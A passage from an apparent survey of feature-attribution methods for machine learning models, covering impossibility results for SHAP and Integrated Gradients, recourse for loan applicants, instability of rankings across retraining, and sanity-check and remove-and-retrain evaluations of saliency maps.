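People also rarely read an attribution map pixel by pixel. A doctor who sees a bright patch over a watermark wants to know whether the network used the watermark, which may cover hundreds of pixels. Scores that are useless for single pixels could still highlight the right region, and these experiments did not test whether they do.

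The argument behind the theorem also extends to regions, however. Suppose a network's output depends only on the average brightness of a patch, following either the rising or the falling model from the previous section. The brightness is 1 in the photograph and 0 in a black baseline. Each model's output is the same at 0 as at 1, so Integrated Gradients gives the patch a total of 0 for both. If all the patch's pixels have the same brightness, each pixel also scores 0. Yet darkening the patch slightly would lower one network's output and raise the other's. Looking at regions therefore doesn't restore the guarantee, though it may still help with the networks people train in practice.

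### Querying the model directly

Someone who can run the model has a simpler way to answer these questions. To find out whether the output depends on a feature nearby, they can try several random values of that feature within the neighbourhood and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.1 that this works if there is a limit L on how steep the model can be. With n queries, the true negative rate is 1 and the true positive rate is

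1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

where δ is the radius of the neighbourhood and ε sets how much variation the user wants to detect.

The true negative rate is 1 because a flat model never produces a different output. If the model does vary, the limit on its steepness prevents the output from changing and returning abruptly, so the output differs across a stretch of the neighbourhood. Each random query has a chance of at least 2ε/(Lδ) of landing in that stretch, so the chance that all n queries miss it is at most (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

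With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the variation. The probability that five queries all miss it is 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08, so five queries detect it about 92% of the time. Ten queries raise this to 99.4%.

The guarantee depends on L, the limit on how steep the model can be, which users of a large network rarely know. If the model can be ten times as steep, each query's chance of detecting an effect falls to 4%, and it takes more than 60 queries to reach a 92% chance. A user who underestimates L may wrongly conclude that a feature has no effect. But any change they observe proves that the output depends on the feature, whatever L is.

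Checking ten features one at a time, with five queries each, takes 50 model runs, fewer than many attributions need. But this misses features that matter only in combination, such as two features that are each sufficient on their own.

Testing joint changes takes many more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 for ten features. The number grows exponentially with the number of features because a query has to land in the right stretch for every feature at once. If the chance is 40% for each feature, it is 0.4¹⁰ for all ten, or about 1 in 9,500, and at least one of 20,000 queries will succeed about 88% of the time. With 20 features, the same success rate would take about 190 million queries.

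### A test on loan decisions

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) uses direct queries for recourse. A feature's score is the share of allowed changes to that feature alone that would get a rejected applicant approved. In the paper's example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

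When there are too many possible values to list, Cheon and colleagues sample 500 per feature. If none of the 500 leads to approval, the user can be 99% confident that fewer than about 1% of the allowed changes would.

They compared these scores with SHAP and LIME on three public lending datasets, listing up to four top features for each rejected applicant, as a US lender might in a rejection letter. For a logistic regression model on one dataset, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that could get the applicant approved on its own.

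Only 41.0% of the rejected applicants could have succeeded by changing a single feature. Another 36.8% needed to change several, and 22.2% could not succeed at all. Even a perfect method would therefore have left 59.0% of the lists without a useful feature. SHAP found such a feature for 22.7% of applicants, a little over half of those who had one. Restricting SHAP to features that people can change raised that 22.7% to 29.7%.

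This failure also differs from the one in the theorem. Logistic regression has a linear logit, which cannot rise near the input and fall further away. SHAP failed here because it does not account for which changes are possible or whether they are large enough to reverse the decision.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that for every model a rule gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong. A user therefore can't get around the theorem by assuming that trained models are simple. The user would need some reason to think that training favours the models their rule gets right.

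Cheon and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce models whose output reverses direction as a feature changes. They trained XGBoost, the decision-tree program, on a credit dataset with continuous features. One applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%, although using less credit normally looks safer. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have been approved only if that income had fallen by at least 581. SHAP listed monthly income in 48.1% of its explanations for this model, but changing income alone could lead to approval in only about a fifth of those cases.

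These examples show that changing an input can move a real model's output in a surprising direction, so a lender would be unwise to base advice on attribution scores without first running the model on the suggested change. The examples don't show that most scores have the wrong sign.

### Seeing more than one attribution

The user in the theorem sees one list of scores and cannot run the model. A rejected applicant who has only a letter fits this description better than a developer does.

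More attributions may not help the applicant much. In the one-feature example from the previous section, with the same baseline of 0, the score at x = 1.1 is +0.1 for the rising model and −0.1 for the falling one, which shows whether the model is rising or falling. But the model's outputs at 1 and 1.1 show this too, so the applicant could have asked for another prediction instead.

Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for explanations of many randomly chosen inputs. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, SHAP explanations remain uninformative by their definition, no matter how many the user sees. The same is true of gradients if the model could be any differentiable function. The SHAP result casts doubt on the common practice of averaging many local SHAP scores to understand the whole model.

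Günther and colleagues' standard is very strict because it requires ruling models out with certainty. After seeing a thousand consistent explanations, a person might reasonably consider some models much less likely than others, but the researchers leave that kind of evidence to future work.

### Moving the baseline closer

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) presents Neighbourhood SHAP, which weakens the effect of this assumption by drawing its comparison inputs mostly from near the input being explained. The method still satisfies the Shapley axioms.

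If the weights shrink with distance without reaching zero, some of the baseline remains outside the neighbourhood and the theorem still applies. The models on which the method fails must then change more sharply further away, which may make them less plausible.

Even a baseline entirely inside the neighbourhood can fail if it is balanced around the input. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. The rising model outputs 0.8 and 1.2 respectively, and the falling model outputs 1.2 and 0.8. Both average 1, the same as their output at the input, so both score 0. A one-sided baseline such as 0.9 avoids this, but computing the scores then amounts to querying the model at 0.9.

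With a close baseline, the scores also no longer show why an applicant's result differs from the average applicant's, which may have been the reason for using SHAP.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) compares a rejected applicant with a different nearby baseline, similar points that the model would accept. This seems more useful for recourse than comparing them with the average person. However, the guarantee that a change would work comes from finding an accepted point, so it covers only the whole change to that point. The Shapley values divide the difference in the model's output between the features, but changing only the highest-scoring feature may not be enough.

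### Restricting the model

The theorem also assumes a rich class of possible models. A developer can avoid its conclusion by using a simpler model, but this helps a user interpret the scores only if the user knows about the restriction.

For example, suppose the user knows that each feature either never lowers the output or never raises it, whatever the other features are. If Integrated Gradients with a single baseline gives a feature a positive score and the feature is above its baseline value, raising it further cannot lower the output, because the slope never changes sign. The output could still be flat near the input, so the score does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output. The restriction also rules out some sensible models, such as a medical model that treats both very low and very high blood sugar as dangerous.

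Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for exactly linear functions but uninformative for nearly linear ones, which stay within a tiny distance of a straight line but may have small wiggles. Such a function looks linear on a graph, but its gradient at any one point can be almost anything, because the point may lie on the side of a wiggle. Instead of relying on the model being nearly linear, a user could check that the gradient is stable around the input. This stability makes the gradient informative without restricting the whole model.

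SHAP can also be uninformative about a fairly simple model if the features are strongly related. Günther and colleagues study a model with two features that are always equal in the data. SHAP with independent removal runs the model on pairs where they are unequal. Changing the model's outputs on those pairs can change the scores without changing any prediction on real data.

### Giving up completeness

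Nguyen found that in practice, attribution scores often fail to sum to the total that completeness requires, especially in mixture-of-experts models. The theorem's conclusion still holds for these scores, because numerical error adds no information about the model's local behaviour. Günther and colleagues make the same point about estimated explanations.

Giving up completeness can help, as the gradient shows, but the user then has no total to divide. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Apollo Research's post *Interpretability* defends Integrated Gradients as a way to measure how strongly parts of one network layer affect parts of the next, and it treats completeness as a basic requirement. One commenter replied that completeness "doesn't seem like a property we need/want". Another answered that scores without some limit on their size hardly count as attributions. The post also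 acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose a baseline.

### Explaining a difference

The best defence of SHAP is that it was designed to answer a different question. Kumar and colleagues, who criticise the method, describe that question as why the model gave this output instead of its average one. A correct answer doesn't have to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly.

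But users may not care how an output compares with the average. In the homeownership example, every applicant gets 0 or 1, so nobody gets the average of 0.5. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game* (not the 2025 paper of that name), want users to choose the comparison deliberately. They compute Shapley values against each reference input separately before summarising them, because a feature's score can be positive against one reference and negative against another. In the linear loan model, an applicant who owes $10,000 gets a debt score of +4 compared with someone who owes $30,000, and −2 compared with someone who owes nothing. Both scores are useful if the applicant knows which comparison each one is based on.

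Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest treating an explanation like any other statistic. An attribution can summarise a function correctly without answering every question about it, just as a mean can for a list of numbers. Researchers then have to explain which human question each summary answers, and Bordt and colleagues say they rarely do.

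Complete methods can do well on questions that suit them. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions about text, tested whether deleting the highest-scoring words affected the output. KernelSHAP and LIME beat random rankings and one-at-a-time removal. This is compatible with the theorem because deleting words is a much larger change than moving a feature slightly.

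In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar argues against "explainability perfectionism", the view that people should not rely on explanation methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. He accepts many of the criticisms, but mostly as guidance for research. His position seems reasonable for a developer looking for bugs, who can test each suspicion by running the model. A rejected loan applicant usually can't run the model, so the lender should test a proposed change on it before recommending that change to the applicant.

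## Other impossibility results

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear scores cannot reliably answer questions about local behaviour. Others have proved conflicts between different properties, such as giving useful advice and changing only gradually with the input.

### Adding up and matching the slope

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region, its output is w·x + b, where the weights w and the constant b are fixed, so the gradient is w throughout the region. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, say that an attribution has weak dependence if its scores within a region depend only on w and b, not on the exact input. They prove that an attribution cannot in general have both weak dependence and completeness.

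If completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, the loan model is enough to prove that scores cannot satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. The whole model is one linear region, and scores with weak dependence cannot change within a region. But raising an applicant's income from $60,000 to $70,000 raises the logit by 3, so if the baseline stays the same, completeness requires the total of the scores to rise by 3 as well.

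Srinivas and Fleuret define completeness more broadly, requiring only a fixed formula that recovers the change in output from the input, the baseline and the scores at both. The gradient meets this definition for the loan model, because multiplying each slope by the feature's change and adding the results gives the change in the logit.

A formula that uses only two inputs and the slopes at those inputs cannot always recover the change in output of a function with bends. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and 2 − ReLU(2 − x) both have a slope of 1 at the baseline x = 0 and a slope of 0 at x = 2.5. Between these points, the first function rises by 1 and the second by 2, so the formula would have to return two different numbers for the same inputs and slopes.

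The general proof works by counting parameters. With n features, the linear function on each region has n weights and a constant, but an attribution has only n scores, so some different linear functions must have the same scores. This step also requires the scores to vary continuously with the weights and the constant. Otherwise, one score could encode two numbers by interleaving their digits.

Integrated Gradients is complete, so it cannot satisfy weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). x2 appears more important at the first input and x1 at the second, although the slopes are (3, 1) at both. Srinivas and Fleuret find the first result counter-intuitive, but it accurately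 describes how the output rose from the baseline, since x2 had the steeper slope for the first two thirds of the line from the baseline to the input.

The conflict with the broader definition comes from the constants, or biases, inside the network. In a ReLU network without biases, the output always equals the gradient multiplied by the input. For other networks, Srinivas and Fleuret restore the total by giving the biases scores too:

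f(x) = Σi xi · ∂f/∂xi + Σk bk · ∂f/∂bk

Full-gradients consist of the slopes and the bias terms. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input term is 0, the first constant gets 1 and the second gets 0. These add up to the correct output, 1, but they don't help someone who wants to know how much x contributed.

The bias scores also depend on how the network is written. At x = 0.5, the two constants in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) get scores of 1 and −1. The network x − ReLU(x − 1) computes the same function, but its only constant gets a score of 0. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine all these scores into one map, FullGrad, and acknowledge that using a single map brings back the original conflict.

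### Fitting one neighbourhood and missing another

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, all fit a linear model to f around the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit. For example, SmoothGrad fits the linear model to the gradients of f at noisy copies of the input, while KernelSHAP fits it to the outputs of f when features are missing.

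Suppose d is the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. Han and colleagues prove that every fitted linear model, however accurate it is in its own neighbourhood, has an error of at least d somewhere in another neighbourhood. This is because the fitted model is itself linear, so its worst-case error is at least d, and the other neighbourhood can be any that contains the input where that error occurs.

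The rising model from the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, 1 − 0.25x + 1.25·ReLU(x − 0.8), is an example. Its gradient at x = 1 gives the line y = x, which is exact between 0.8 and 1.2 but wrong by 1 at x = 0. The flat line through the model's outputs at 0 and 1 is exact at those two points but wrong by 0.2 at 0.8 and 1.2. Every line is wrong by at least about 0.17 somewhere between 0 and 1.2.

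The theorem sets no limit when the model is linear, because d is then 0 and one explanation can fit everywhere. For other models, Han and colleagues advise users to choose the neighbourhood first and then a method that fits it. The theorem does not rule out a good fit in the chosen neighbourhood, since the neighbourhood where the explanation fails may be far from any input the user cares about.

Users can check the fit by comparing the linear model's predictions with the network's outputs on altered inputs that the method did not use for fitting. Han and colleagues know of no LIME software that does this.

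### Recourse and gradual change

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models it is impossible to give rejected applicants advice that works while also giving almost the same advice to applicants with almost the same data.

Fokkema and colleagues suppose that each person can change their input by at most some distance. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever the person can reach an input with a good enough outcome, the scores point towards such an input. If the person can't reach one, the scores can be anything. With one feature, a positive score means the person should increase it and a negative score means they should decrease it. The size of the score doesn't matter. They call an attribution robust if its scores vary continuously with the input.

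An attribution method can easily satisfy either property alone. A method that points to the nearest acceptable input always provides recourse when recourse is possible, and a method that gives every input the same scores is continuous.

To see the conflict, suppose a model accepts x if |x| is at least 1, and a person can change x by at most 1. A person at −0.1 can reach −1 but not 1, so the score there must be negative. A person at 0.1 can reach 1 but not −1, so the score there must be positive. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. But a score of zero gives no direction, and everyone in that range has recourse, including the person at 0, who can reach both −1 and 1.

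Fokkema and colleagues give a practical example with the same structure. A program accepts a profile picture if the average brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. If the two are equally bright, the user can get the picture accepted by making the background either lighter or darker. When Fokkema and colleagues applied the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME to such a picture, none pointed to a useful change. The gradient methods gave every pixel a score of 0. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same positive score, but brightening the whole picture equally leaves the contrast unchanged.

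The conflict arises when some people must move left, others must move right, and everyone between them has recourse. It disappears in the first example if people can move only 0.9, because those between −0.1 and 0.1 then have no recourse and the score can pass through zero there. It also disappears if people can move by 2, because everyone the model rejects can then reach 1, so the score can be positive for all of them.

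Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any maximum distance, some continuous model produces the conflict, provided the inputs cover a long enough range. The model can be as simple as x² if people want to raise its output by a certain amount.

When the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues prioritize recourse. This seems right, because the people at −0.01 and 0.01 in the example should get opposite advice, since different moves work for them.

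Their most interesting proposal is to return a set of attributions that covers many or all of the directions that work. For the people the model rejects in the example, the set contains only "left" below 0, both directions at 0, and only "right" above 0. No score has to pass through zero, but the set still changes abruptly at 0. It is therefore continuous only in a weaker sense, in which a small step away from any input can remove options but not add new ones.

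Another solution is to explain the decision with a more abstract feature. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected picture, though the user must still decide how.

The conflict also disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning the straight line between any two of them contains only accepted inputs. The nearest accepted input is then unique and moves continuously with x, but few complex models meet this condition.

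### What an explanation can rule out

The results that Günther and colleagues proved about gradients and SHAP depend on an exact definition of "informative". The definition starts with a set F of functions that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction at an input x0 narrows F to the set P of functions with the same output at x0. The explanation narrows P to the set E of functions that could also have received that explanation.

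They then draw a random sample S of n inputs. Let P|S be all the lists of predictions that functions in P can produce on the sample, and E|S all the lists that functions in E can produce. The explanation is informative for samples of size n if

Pr(E|S is strictly smaller than P|S) > 0

In other words, the explanation must have some chance of ruling out a list of predictions that was still possible after seeing f(x0). A method is informative for F if this holds for every function in F, almost every x0 and every large enough n. It is fully uninformative if this fails for every function in F, almost every x0 and every n.

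The definition concerns predictions because an explanation can rule out some functions and still be useless. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except at its splits, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. A gradient of 0 at x0 rules out trees that split exactly at x0, but it does not restrict the predictions on a random sample.

How informative an attribution is also depends on what the user already knows. Gradients are informative about linear functions in general, but not to a user who already knows that every slope is 1.

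Günther and colleagues also apply the definition to anchors and counterfactuals, two kinds of explanation that are not attributions. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above $50,000 and debt below $20,000", together with its precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as x0. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different decision from x0.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
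|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness; all polynomials | functions with limits on steepness and on how fast the slope changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP, independent removal | trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision strictly between 0 and 1 | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
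| Anchor with precision 1 | – | trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | trees of limited depth; functions with limited steepness, if the user also sees the counterfactual's output |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

The negative results all have proofs like the earlier one for SHAP, in which a complex enough function fits any finite sample and still produces the required explanation.

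The nearest counterfactual avoids this problem because it describes the whole region around x0. If the nearest input with a different decision is at distance 2, every closer input gets the same decision as x0. But programs that search for counterfactuals rarely guarantee that they have found the nearest one.

The result for anchors shows that the definition is strict enough to exclude rules most people would find informative. Among 100 random people who satisfy a rule with 95% precision, about 95 will get the applicant's decision. The rule still counts as uninformative because a deep enough tree could give all 100 people the other decision even if the rule's overall precision is 95%.

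An earlier version of the paper defined informative explanations differently, based on how well the functions in P and E can fit random labels. Any explanation that is informative by the earlier definition is also informative by the current one, so the current negative results are stronger.

Giving the user a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation avoids this problem. For example, a tree of depth K has at most 2^K different outputs, so each output the user learns leaves fewer possibilities for the rest.

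### Rankings that change after retraining

Attributions can also change when a model is retrained. Suppose a lender's table has two identical income columns, x1 and x2. One training run might produce the model 3·x1 and another 3·x2. The two models make the same prediction for every applicant, but x1 ranks above x2 in the first and below it in the second.

Caraker and colleagues use such reversals to prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and free of ties. A faithful ranking places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first one more importance. A stable ranking is the same for every retrained model. A ranking free of ties, which they call "complete", always places one of two features above the other. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to scores adding up.

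The proof assumes that two training runs can produce models f and f′ in which features j and k have opposite orders of importance. For f, a ranking without ties must place one feature above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also places j above k for f′. But k is more important in f′, so a faithful ranking would place k above j, which is a contradiction.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the order can reverse. Caraker and colleagues argue that this assumption holds when correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training method is random but has no built-in preference between them.

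Correlation alone does not make the importance ranking of two features unstable. In a set of loan records, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as important. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their order flipped at a rate of 48%, close to the maximum of 50%.

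To find out how common this is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of the two features. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 features.

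The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair, and datasets with more features have more pairs. The paper's introduction wrongly describes the 68% as the share of datasets where the most important feature changed.

Such changes could still affect people. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the rejection would have depended on which model was used.

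They also formalised their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The main theorem needs no assumption about the models beyond the reversal. Some other results, including formulas for how unequal the scores become, rely on additional axioms about training. Lean verifies that these results follow from the axioms, but not that real training satisfies them. The argument does not rely on the paper's misstatement, mentioned earlier, of the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

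Caraker and colleagues avoid the impossibility by training several models, averaging each feature's importance across them and accepting ties. Two interchangeable features have the same expected importance, so their averages get closer as the number of models grows. The averages are rarely exactly equal, so the user needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error and treat the features as tied if the result is below 1.96.

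If two features differ slightly in importance, averaging can eventually reveal the correct order. To reduce the rate of wrong orders to 5%, the number of models must be about

M = 2.71 · (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the true difference in average importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. For the two tumour measurements, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which gives 120 models. With 25 models, the flip rate was still 29.8%. Caraker and colleagues report a rate of 0 with 50, but they had trained only 50 models in total. If they sampled without replacement, every average of 50 would be the same, so the zero may not mean much.

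Averaging also changes what the ranking describes. A scientist who wants to know which measurements generally help to predict cancer should prefer the average, because a single model's ranking may be due to its random seed. But an applicant's rejection came from one particular model, and the average of 25 others may give a high rank to a feature that this model did not use.

### The conflicts side by side

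In this table, "recoverable output" is Srinivas and Fleuret's broader definition of completeness.

| Result | Properties that conflict | Premise | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilodeau and colleagues | completeness, linearity, and guaranteed better-than-chance answers about local behaviour | a rich class of models, and a baseline partly outside the neighbourhood | run the model on nearby inputs |
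| Srinivas and Fleuret | recoverable output, and the same scores throughout a linear region | a piecewise linear model with biases | give the biases scores too |
| Han and colleagues | a close fit in one neighbourhood and in every other | a model too complex for the explanation to match everywhere | choose the neighbourhood first |
| Fokkema and colleagues | always pointing to available recourse, and changing continuously with the input | people who need opposite changes, with recourse for everyone between them | return several directions |
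| Günther and colleagues | allowing arbitrarily complex models, and ruling out predictions with certainty | explanations that complex models can match without restricting their predictions on a finite sample | state a limit on the model's complexity, or guarantee a region with the same decision |
| Caraker and colleagues | a ranking that is faithful to each model, the same for all models, and free of ties | retraining that can reverse the order of two features | average over models and accept ties |

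## Experiments that test attributions

Researchers can check an attribution for the loan model against its coefficients, but they don't know the correct scores for a trained image classifier. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that someone who already knew which pixels mattered to the network would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, for example by changing the network and checking whether the scores change too.

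### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. At each stage, they compared the new attribution map with the original. If the map stays the same even after all the weights have been replaced, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

Guided backpropagation failed this test on every network and dataset tested, because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map by using gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's map by the one from guided backpropagation, also failed.

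The results for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient depend on how the user reads the map. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the weights in several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

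Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which explains the outline. For a white digit on a black background, even a random gradient produces a map in the shape of the digit. Someone who looks only at where the map is bright could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, this network did no better than random guessing. The gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures that closely resembled those from the methods that failed.

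*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test on eight methods. Random weights changed the attributions of every method that leaves the backward pass of gradients unmodified, and also those of DeepLIFT.

### What the randomisation test can miss

When a digit is the only object in an image, a trained network and a random one might both respond mainly to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps for the two networks may then be due to the task and not to the attribution method. They built tasks where the two networks should respond to different things. One task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the correct label. In their example maps, the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso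 for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned, at least when the picture contains something irrelevant. The earlier objections to it still apply, such as its opposite scores for two networks that compute the same glove function. The result also shows that passing the randomisation test is a weak requirement, as Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge.

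The test is even less suitable for ranking methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that noise improves the results. Maps are commonly compared by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would get a nearly perfect result, because its maps before and after randomisation would be unrelated. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, so they have an advantage in this test.

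A faithful map also shouldn't change completely when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so the grass should score 0 before and after randomisation. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. Binder and colleagues prove a formula showing that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Many image networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past the randomised layers unchanged.

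Binder and colleagues then tested the methods on 1,000 photographs by replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified patches that mattered more to the prediction than those identified by the gradient, input times gradient or Integrated Gradients. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from the randomisation test. Binder and four of the co-authors had helped to develop LRP, but the team's argument about noise does not depend on it. The team recommends using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all.

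In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. One version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. As Binder and colleagues would predict, the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank, but only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

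The other version drops the comparison of maps. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy H of the resulting histogram, which is low when most scores are nearly equal and high when they are spread evenly over the bins. The test result is

(H after randomising − H before) / H before

and Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to have a positive result, because a random network should produce a less orderly explanation. None of the ten methods they tested was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. This measure has its own blind spot, since a histogram does not record where the scores are. If randomising the weights moved all the high scores from a dog to the sofa beside it, the result could be exactly 0.

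### Deletion and insertion curves

Randomisation shows whether scores depend on the network, but not whether the highest-scoring features affect the output most. To test that, researchers often use a deletion curve. They remove features from the highest score to the lowest, run the network after each step, and plot the output. A steep early fall is evidence for the method. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the features back in the same order, so a steep early rise is good.

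These curves depend only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would not change them. Different orders can also produce the same curves. In the glove example, with two left gloves and one right glove, deleting either kind reduces the number of pairs from 1 to 0, and then deleting the other kind changes nothing. The attributions (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) therefore all have the same deletion curve and the same insertion curve.

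The output can also fall because an image with missing pixels is unlike the images the network was trained on, the problem described earlier for removal methods. Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, and the original network could not use it.

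### Removing features and retraining

This result led Hooker and colleagues to a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

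The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method is supposed to be at finding informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each altered dataset to check that the results were stable.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing random pixels, at every percentage of pixels removed and on all three image datasets. SmoothGrad was no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

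The three basic methods did slightly better than random when Hooker and colleagues squared their scores, so their failure is less dramatic than it looks. Squaring scores changes their order only if some are negative. This suggests that the original rankings put pixels with large negative scores last, although such pixels can be informative. A user who wants to know which pixels matter in either direction should rank by absolute value.

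### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues use artificial data to defend retraining. Only 4 of the 16 features in the data contain information about the answer, and they ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it held steady until they had removed all 12 uninformative features and started on the other 4.

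This example also shows a weakness of retraining. All 16 features contain a shared source of noise, and the best linear model generally uses the 12 uninformative features to help cancel it. The original model therefore depends on those 12 features, and removing them worsens its predictions. The retrained model cancels the noise with the 4 informative features alone. The "worst" ranking may therefore describe the original model better than the test suggests.

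Copied features cause a similar problem. Suppose a network uses one of two identical columns and ignores the other. An attribution that gives all the credit to the column in use is correct, but when the tester removes that column and retrains, the new network learns to use the copy and its accuracy does not fall. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more features are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) describes retraining as more a test of whether a method finds the dataset's key features than a test of a particular model. Retraining is therefore useful for studying data but poorly suited to debugging a network already in use.

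The shape of the removed area also matters. In tests on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when Integrated Gradients was used to choose which pixels to remove, retrained networks kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. GradCAM and another method with smooth maps did much better. Smoothing the maps of the paper's own method made it perform as well as those two, which suggests that smoothness itself improves the result.

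Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area from bird photographs. Neither choice uses any information about the network. With half of each image removed, retrained accuracy was 71.0% for scattered pixels and 28.2% for rectangles. A network can probably guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

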